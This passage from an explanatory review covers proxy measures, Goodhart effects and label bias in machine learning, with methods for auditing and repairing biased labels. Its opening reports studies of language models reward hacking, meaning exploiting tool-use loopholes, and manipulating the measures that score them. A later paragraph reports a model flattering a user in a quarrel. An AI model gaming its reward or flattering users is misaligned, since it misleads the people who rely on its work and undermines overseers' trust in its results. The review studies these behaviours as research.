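Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut during training, in environments where the answer could be found. That is plausible, though the study didn't observe the training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites suggestive evidence from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models exploit loopholes when they use software tools. DeepSeek-V3 did so 0.6% of the time, and a version with further reinforcement learning (training by reward) did so 13.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited no loopholes. *EvalSafetyGap* warns that such rates depend heavily on the tasks, so a rate of zero on one benchmark is weak evidence about how a model will behave on harder problems.

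*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) argued that adversarial Goodhart was unlikely in its experiments because the models weren't capable enough to manipulate the measure used to score them. It warned that this could change, and the newer results suggest it has.

### Do metrics distort values?

These failures raise the question of whether people should use proxies as goals at all. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen criticises what he calls value capture, in which a simplified metric replaces a richer value. Someone who cares about health begins to care about their step count instead, or a university that cares about good research begins to care about citations. Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science*, argue that making a proxy more legible can make it less faithful to what it represents.

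Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, agrees that such cases go wrong but doubts that distortion alone explains why. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and a rough measure may still be the best guide to action when the true value is too complicated to measure. Neth therefore uses a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to examine when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

Suppose the value of the world is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), and limited resources mean 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.3, for a total of 6.6. Now suppose only happiness is measurable, so a planner maximises x. If the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, the planner can first use up spare resources, and the total rises from 6 to nearly 6.6. After that, x can rise only if y falls. The planner ends with x at 4.25 and y at 0, for a total of 4.25, well below the starting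 total of 6.

The general theorem is that fully maximising such a proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level, as long as each good thing uses up resources. But maximising the proxy isn't always worse than doing nothing. If the world had started at x = 2 and y = 2, a total of 4, the planner would have improved it slightly. Neth argues that maximising the proxy eventually leaves us worse off if we now have so much of some unmeasured good that no gain could make up for losing it. For example, a university department that counts publications may gain by publishing a little more at slightly lower quality, but not if its papers become worthless.

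That condition seems realistic for most things people care about. However, the theorem is about the long run and doesn't establish when the decline begins, so it doesn't count against using a proxy in moderation. The most practical policy Neth considers is to pursue a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving. But if Nguyen is right, people who pursue a metric for long enough may lose that sense, because they have come to judge success by the metric itself. This makes the two objections more serious together than either is alone.

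### Who bears the cost

The theorem also applies when a proxy leaves out the welfare of some group of people. A system that maximises the proxy will sacrifice that group whenever doing so frees resources for something the proxy measures. Neth compares a proxy to a bargain struck by only some of the parties. Flattery works a little like this when a user asks about a quarrel, because only the user rates the answer. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering model was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel.

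A proxy can also include everyone but fit some groups better than others. Suppose groups A and B have the same range of quality, but the firm's score correlates with quality at 0.7 in A and only 0.4 in B. If the firm interviews everyone who scores above 2, it will interview equal shares of both groups. But among outstanding applicants, with a true quality of 2, it will interview 20% from A and 10% from B.

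Correcting for the error, as *Embedded Agency* suggests, would make things worse for B. A score of 2 predicts a quality of 1.4 in group A, but an applicant from B would need 3.5 for the same prediction. About 1 in 44 people in A would qualify, compared with 1 in 4,300 in B. The firm's estimates would be as accurate as its data allow, but nearly all the harm from the poor measurement would fall on B.

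Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that the posts the algorithm promoted matched Democrats' values less well than Republicans'. In autumn 2024, they compared the values that 715 US users of X said they held, such as tradition or caring, with the values in the promoted posts. The average correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

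Replies may explain the difference. People tended to like or repost posts that fit their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that didn't. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring more posts like it, a feedback loop similar to the one in predictive policing. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, and their data on personal engagement come from only 149 people.

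Some groups also have more resources than others to game a proxy. Suppose 1,000 equally good applicants compete for 100 interviews at a firm, and half of them can afford a coach who raises their score by half a standard deviation without making them any better at the job. If scores are otherwise normally distributed, the coached half will get about 71 of the interviews and the other half about 29, whereas without coaching each half would get about 50. The firm may not notice a problem, because everyone it interviews still has a high score.

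## How to test and repair a proxy

The algorithm that chose patients for extra care predicted cost accurately and was well calibrated, so a developer who checked it only against its own label would have approved it. Testing a proxy requires evidence from outside the label. Repairing one usually does too, because no method can recover information about the target that the data don't contain.

### Questions to ask of any measure

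Social scientists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapts their methods to machine learning.

The most basic property of a measure is reliability, which means that it gives the same result twice if nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a "value-added" model, which infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. Some reliability checks take very little effort. Britain's Universal Credit system added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within each monthly period, so someone paid monthly on 30 March and 29 April could appear to earn twice their actual income and lose benefits. The developers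 could have found this by moving the start of the period by a few days and comparing the results.

Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended concept. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven types.

| Type of validity | What a developer can ask | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A respected teacher scores 6, then 96 |
| Content | Does the measure include everything that belongs to the concept, and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, so a rich artist who earns little appears to have low social status |
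| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | A teacher scores badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it correlate with other things only as much as it should? | A measure of social status correlates perfectly with sex |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that aren't part of the measure? | Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differ in health |
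| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers have found out about the concept? | Students from wealthy families have low incomes but good health |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Teachers narrow their lessons to what the test covers |

Passing one of these checks can be very weak evidence that a proxy is valid. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out that an implausible measure is probably invalid, but a plausible one may be invalid too. Agreement between measures can also mislead, because two risk scores that both predict arrest will correlate well even if arrest is a poor measure of crime. Some correlations with race or sex are to be expected. Social status is related to race in the United States, so a measure of status that did not correlate with race would be suspect.

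### Auditing a label

An audit goes further by comparing the label with a better measure of the target. The 2019 study of health care costs was an audit of this kind. The steps for a health system might be:

1. Write down the target and find something closer to it than the label, such as a full medical assessment.
2. Divide patients into bands by score, and draw a random sample from each group in each band.
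3. Have doctors assess these patients without seeing their scores or their spending.
4. Compare the groups' average need within each band.
5. Report the gap with its margin of error.

Suppose the doctors assess 200 patients from each of two groups, all with scores just above the cut-off. They find an average of 4.5 conditions in one group and 3.9 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2. The gap is 0.6, with a margin of error of about 0.4, so the label probably understates the first group's need. With 50 patients from each group, the margin would be about 0.8, and a gap of 0.6 could easily be due to chance.

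The audit sample should include cases with negative labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) audits an AI model's labels for whether job advertisements offered remote work. About 95% of the advertisements marked as remote were remote, but an estimate based on the labels was nearly 40% too low because of errors among the unmarked advertisements. Checking only the marked advertisements would have missed these errors. The paper also hides the pay from the people reading the advertisements, who might otherwise be quicker to call a well-paid job remote. In one audit, 350 advertisements were enough to show which kind of error mattered more.

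*Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports experiments in which the same level of label error caused a percentage change in calibration error about 1.5 times as large for the minority group as for the majority. A simple random sample would also contain few people from the minority, so an auditor should usually oversample that group.

The better measure will also have errors because, as Chew and colleagues stress, a human judgement is a measurement too. If doctors underrate pain in the same patients whose spending is too low, the audit will understate the bias.

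Sometimes no better measure is available. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) instead examines where a model's predictions disagree with its labels, and whether the disagreements are concentrated in one group. This can reveal moderate bias, but it works less well when the model has learned the label errors, which is likely when they are severe and consistent.

### Does the score predict something it shouldn't?

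Coston turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. The developer lists some permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the target, and an impermissible one, such as race. The score passes if it predicts the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one. It can still predict race to some extent, because race may be correlated with the target.

The main example uses a dataset of law school students. A simple model predicts from admission test scores and college grades whether a student's first-year grades will be above the median. The permissible outcomes are first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The test then works as follows:

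1. Using separate data, recalibrate the score for each outcome, so that it becomes a probability of good grades, of passing the bar, or of being white.
2. For each student, calculate how far each probability was from what happened (the loss), and rank the outcomes from best to worst predicted.
3. Average the impermissible outcome's rank over all students.
4. Shuffle the losses within each student many times, to see how often chance alone would produce an average rank as bad.

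The model passed for sex, which was the worst-predicted outcome for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91%. Coston then tried a model trained to make race hard for a second model, called an "adversary", to predict. The new scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16), but they also failed.

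However, even a random score would fail the test for race, because 93% of students in these data are white. Recalibration would turn a random score into a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades for every student. The prediction about race would then be closer to the truth than the prediction about grades for nearly every white student. Coston recalibrates partly to remove the effect of such differences in base rates, but recalibration can't remove all of it.

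The area under the curve (AUC) gives better evidence about the original model because it doesn't depend on base rates. It was 0.89 for race, compared with 0.63 for first-year grades, 0.65 for overall grades and 0.76 for the bar exam, so the concern about that model is justified. The failure of the adversarial model is much harder to interpret. A developer could avoid the problem by measuring how much the score improves on guessing the average for each outcome, then comparing those improvements.

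Coston also tested COMPAS, the criminal risk score, with rearrest as the permissible outcome. The score clearly did not predict rearrest better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25, though base rates may again be part of the reason, since most defendants were older. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above the significance threshold of 0.025, which was set to account for running two tests.

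Failing the test is officially inconclusive, since the sample may have been too small. Coston recommends collecting more data and then reconsidering the target, and warns against adjusting the model until it passes. Passing is also limited evidence, because a score could predict rearrest much better than race and still be a poor guide to who commits crimes.

### How much label error would change the answer?

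If nobody can observe the target even for a sample, developers can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how wrong the label would have to be to overturn a finding.

The hiring model described earlier seemed fair because, among people with good reviews, it rejected 20% of men and 20% of women. Of 100 women, 40 had good reviews, and the model rejected 8 of them. The other 60 had poor reviews, and the model rejected 48. If managers wrongly gave poor reviews to some women who were good at the job, the true false negative rate for women depends on how many such women there were and how many of them the model shortlisted.

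| Good women with poor reviews | Rate if the model shortlisted them all | Rate if it rejected them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 19% | 26% |
| 6 | 17% | 30% |
| 10 | 16% | 36% |

If the firm considers a gap of 10 percentage points unacceptable, six wrong reviews could overturn its finding. The firm then has to judge whether that many errors are plausible.

Fawkes and colleagues automate this kind of calculation. The user draws a diagram of what influences the label, sets a limit on how many labels could be wrong, and adds any other assumptions. Software then finds the smallest and largest gap consistent with those assumptions. The researchers applied it to 14 datasets and three types of model. Comparisons of selection rates were the most robust, followed by comparisons of error rates. The most fragile measure was predictive parity, which compares the share of selected people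 in each group who have a positive label.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. For example, if managers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions, the rate for women is exactly 20% in every row of the table. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can create a false sense of security, and they advise starting with as few as possible. That seems right, because starting with few shows which assumption the conclusion depends on.

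### Choosing another label, or several

Often the best repair is to predict a different outcome. At the hospital in the 2019 study, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top-scoring group. This repair requires a second record whose errors are less related to group membership. A count of diagnoses only partly meets that requirement.

Developers and auditors often look for the source of unfairness elsewhere before they examine the choice of target. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lending company Upstart, which began in 2020 under an agreement with the law firm Relman Colfax and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The investigators found a gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants, then retrained the model on many combinations of features. They found a version with a smaller gap and somewhat lower accuracy,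 but by then Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues argue that tools for tracing unfairness to its source, which may be the choice of target, could have found a good alternative sooner. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this case.

Another option is to combine several labels. Jacobs and Wallach compare income, as a measure of social and economic status, with a broader official measure that also covers wealth, education, occupation, economic pressure, location and family size. The broader measure would include the artist's wealth.

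Averaging several measures works better against random errors than against bias. If three measures of health need have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, the error in their average has a standard deviation of about 0.6. But suppose that, for patients with poor access to care, spending understates need by 0.9 units, diagnoses by 0.3 and laboratory tests not at all. The average understates need by 0.4, which is better than spending alone but worse than laboratory tests alone. A developer who knows that one measure is biased should usually leave it out or give it little weight.

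The choice of weights is partly a value judgement, since they determine how much each aspect of need counts. If the developer has accurate measurements for some people, they can use these to help set the weights. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) mentions a version of the next method in which each proxy gets its own weight.

### Correcting many labels with a few good ones

A health system can't give everyone a full medical assessment, but it could assess a few hundred patients and use the results to correct estimates for the rest. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a general method for doing this. For an average, the formula is

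corrected average = λG + (Z − λg)

G is the average of the proxy among the many people without an accurate measurement. In the small sample, Z is the average of the accurate measurement and g is the average of the proxy. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the proxy.

Suppose the health system counts every $1,000 of spending as one unit of need, and λ is 1.

| | Poor access to care | Good access to care |
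|---|---|---|
| Patients with spending data only | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Their average need, judged by spending (G) | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Patients with a full assessment | 400 | 400 |
| Their average need, judged by assessment (Z) | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Their average need, judged by spending (g) | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| Corrected average | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Judged by spending, patients with poor access appear to need 30% less care than the other group. The assessments show that spending understates their need by 0.9 units, and adding this to the spending-based estimate of 2.1 gives 3.0, the same as for the other group. The assessments alone would have given 3.1 for patients with poor access and 2.9 for the others. The formula removes this small difference because it accounts for the assessed patients' spending, which happened to be slightly above their group's average for those with poor access and slightly below it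 for the others.

The sample must be random, but the proxy doesn't have to be good. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight λ on the proxy, even when the proxy is biased. A good proxy reduces the number of accurate measurements needed. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the fraction saved is roughly R², the square of the proxy's correlation with the target. If spending and need have a correlation of 0.8, R² is 0.64, and about 144 assessments with the spending data are as informative as 400 without it.

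With very small samples, a weak proxy can make the estimate worse, because there is too little data to choose a good λ. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves that, for normally distributed data, the proxy's correlation with the accurate measurements must be at least 1/√(n − 2) to improve the estimate, where n is the number of accurate measurements. This minimum is 0.05 for 402 patients but 0.33 for 11, which may be all that an audit has for a small minority.

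The method's main limitation for fairness is that it corrects only averages. The health system can use it to learn that two groups have equal need, but not to correct an individual patient's score. The health system also has to make the correction separately for each group, because a single correction for everyone would raise both averages by the same amount and leave the gap of 0.9 in place.

### Undoing known error rates

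Individual scores can be corrected if developers know how often the label is wrong in each group. In the earlier policing example, the police recorded 30% of offenders in the lightly policed group and 60% in the other. Dividing the recorded rates of 9% and 18% by these shares gives the true rate of 30% for both groups. If there are also false records, the formula is

p = (recorded probability − f) / (1 − m − f)

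where m is the share of offenders whom the records miss and f is the share of non-offenders with a false record.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) builds such corrections into training. A neural network estimates the true label, and a short program applies the assumed error rates to that estimate to predict the recorded label. Training compares this prediction with the records. After training, the developer removes the program and uses the network's estimate directly.

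They tested this on data about 856 students, with both exam results and human annotators' guesses of those results. An earlier study had primed the annotators to be biased against male students. A model trained on the guesses with this correction predicted a gap between male and female students close to the true one, and it predicted the real results better than the other fairness methods they tried.

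The correction needs error rates from another source, such as an audit. The model can't learn them from the biased labels, because those labels fit many different error rates equally well. Small mistakes in the rates did little harm in simulations, but large ones can be serious. If a developer believed that the police recorded 45% of offenders in the lightly policed group when they actually recorded 30%, the estimated offending rate for that group would be 20%, a third too low.

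It also assumes that errors depend only on the characteristics in the program. In celebrity photographs with unreliable labels for whether the mouth was slightly open, the label errors were related to smiling, image blur and high cheekbones. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for one, but achieved only part of the improvement that came from training on clean labels.

### Limiting the model to stated criteria

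Isley and colleagues propose that developers ask experts what they look for and let the model use only those features. This repair requires neither error rates nor better labels. It applies the idea that dropping features can improve predictions of the target when the label is biased.

They tested it on the master's programme applications whose scores they had biased in favour of men. The admissions staff already had a scoring guide. The researchers watched them work, compared preliminary model scores with the staff's judgements, and revised their list of measures. The final list had 396 measures: 335 from transcripts, 39 from recommendation letters, 14 from essays and 8 from CVs. They include the grade in microeconomics, the strength of a recommender's endorsement and the clarity of the writing. Language models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series then scored every application on each measure. An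 application's scores form a "rubric embedding", a list of numbers like an ordinary text embedding, except that each number has a meaning.

The rubric contained far less information about an applicant's sex than the text did.

| What the model receives | AUC for predicting the applicant's sex |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 99.6% |
| Text embeddings after removing names, pronouns and similar cues | 81.3% |
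| Rubric embeddings | 61.7% |

When the researchers switched an application from male to female, the rubric model's score hardly changed, however strong the bias in the labels. They then compared each model's top 20% of applicants. At every level of bias, the rubric model chose the most balanced class and the one with the highest original scores from the admissions staff. That class's college grades and standardised test scores were competitive but not always the best.

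The other repairs had different weaknesses. Removing names and pronouns left subtler clues in the text, so the model could still pick up the bias. Orthogonalisation, which removes from the embeddings whatever correlates with sex, pushes the model towards choosing men and women in proportion to how many of each apply, even if one group is stronger. The class chosen this way had lower scores than the class chosen by the rubric model.

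Marginalisation scores a male and a female version of each application and averages the two scores. It chose fewer women and a weaker class than the rubric model did. Even when trained on unbiased labels, the text model had scored the male versions slightly lower, apparently because it used sex as a proxy for qualities that the embeddings did not capture. Averaging removed this difference, so women lost some credit they had earned.

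The results were similar with two other types of model, with a different text embedding, and when the added bias favoured white applicants. They also held when the researchers replaced the staff's scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses, for students who enrolled in 2024. The rubric model still showed almost no bias with a random tenth of the features, but it chose a weaker class.

The method failed in one important test. The researchers changed the labels to reward applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still treated the male and female versions of an application alike and chose more women than the text model did. But because these subjects were in the rubric, it learned to overvalue them. As the bias grew, the quality of the class it selected fell below the text model's. Even a rubric that keeps out irrelevant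 features can't stop a biased label from giving relevant ones the wrong weight.

The design of the main test also favoured the method, because the researchers treated the staff's scores as the truth and built the rubric from the guide the staff had scored with. The rubric was therefore bound to contain most of what mattered. This makes the test with grades valuable, although it covers only students who were admitted and enrolled. An employer without an agreed guide might leave something important out of the rubric or write its own prejudices into it.

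### Why fairness constraints can backfire

Many developers respond to a gap by imposing a fairness constraint, such as requiring the model to have the same false negative rate for men and women. If the label is biased, the constraint may leave the harm in place. The hiring model already met this requirement when measured against the reviews, yet it rejected 32% of the good female candidates and 20% of the good male candidates.

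A fairness constraint applied to a proxy can even create a gap. Suppose that 50 men and 50 women are good employees, and managers give good reviews to all of them except 10 of the women. A model shortlists 40 of the men and 40 of the women, including 36 of the women with good reviews. By true quality, it treats men and women equally. But it rejects 20% of the men with good reviews and only 10% of the women with good reviews (4 of 40), so by the reviews it seems to favour women. A constraint that equalised these two rates could make the model reject more good women than good men.

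If the firm raises the threshold for women until both rates are 20%, the model will shortlist only 32 of the women with good reviews. Even if it keeps the 4 good women on the shortlist who lack good reviews, it will reject 14 of the 50 good women, or 28%. The firm will have introduced a disadvantage for women while trying to be fair.

The harm can also fall on the group with accurate labels. In an experiment with census data, *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) reversed 30% of women's labels at random, then trained one model normally and another with the constraint that true positive rates be equal for women and men. The constrained model was less accurate for men, whose labels were correct. The paper also notes that constraints can improve accuracy when label errors are equally common in every group, so a developer needs to know something about the errors to judge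 whether a constraint will help.

Tests on the biased label won't reveal the damage. In the student data, the other fairness methods appeared better than Adriaensen and colleagues' correction when tested on the annotators' biased guesses, but they did worse on the real exam results.

A constraint on selection rates avoids the biased label, but it doesn't identify which people in each group the firm should select, and it may be unfair if the groups really differ. Black and colleagues also worry that a constraint can hide the source of a problem, because people have little reason to look for it once the measured gap has closed.

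### When not to build the model

Some proxies can't be repaired well enough. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people shouldn't use a measurement where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. Coston likewise suggests that when a validity test fails, developers should ask whether the task is suitable for prediction at all. Black and colleagues found in their survey that researchers have given this question little attention.

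The case for stopping is strongest when nobody can measure the target more accurately, even in a small sample, when a plausible amount of label error would reverse the conclusions, and when mistakes would seriously harm the people being scored. The developer of the coeliac disease model, who had labels only for patients who already looked ill, stopped for roughly these reasons.

Abandoning the model has drawbacks too, because someone will still make the decision. A manager who reads CVs also relies on proxies, and may be less consistent than a model. So a developer should compare the model with the process it would replace, including how easily people can challenge mistakes in each.

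Value-added scores for teachers do badly by that comparison. School districts have used them to decide whether teachers keep their jobs, often with no way to contest the result. One widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more students who were non-white, poor, learning English or receiving special education. Better teachers may avoid those schools, but Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect existing inequalities. A district could still use such scores to decide which classrooms to visit, where an error wastes an hour of someone's time. Using them to dismiss a teacher whose principal, colleagues and students' parents all say she is excellent is much harder to justify.
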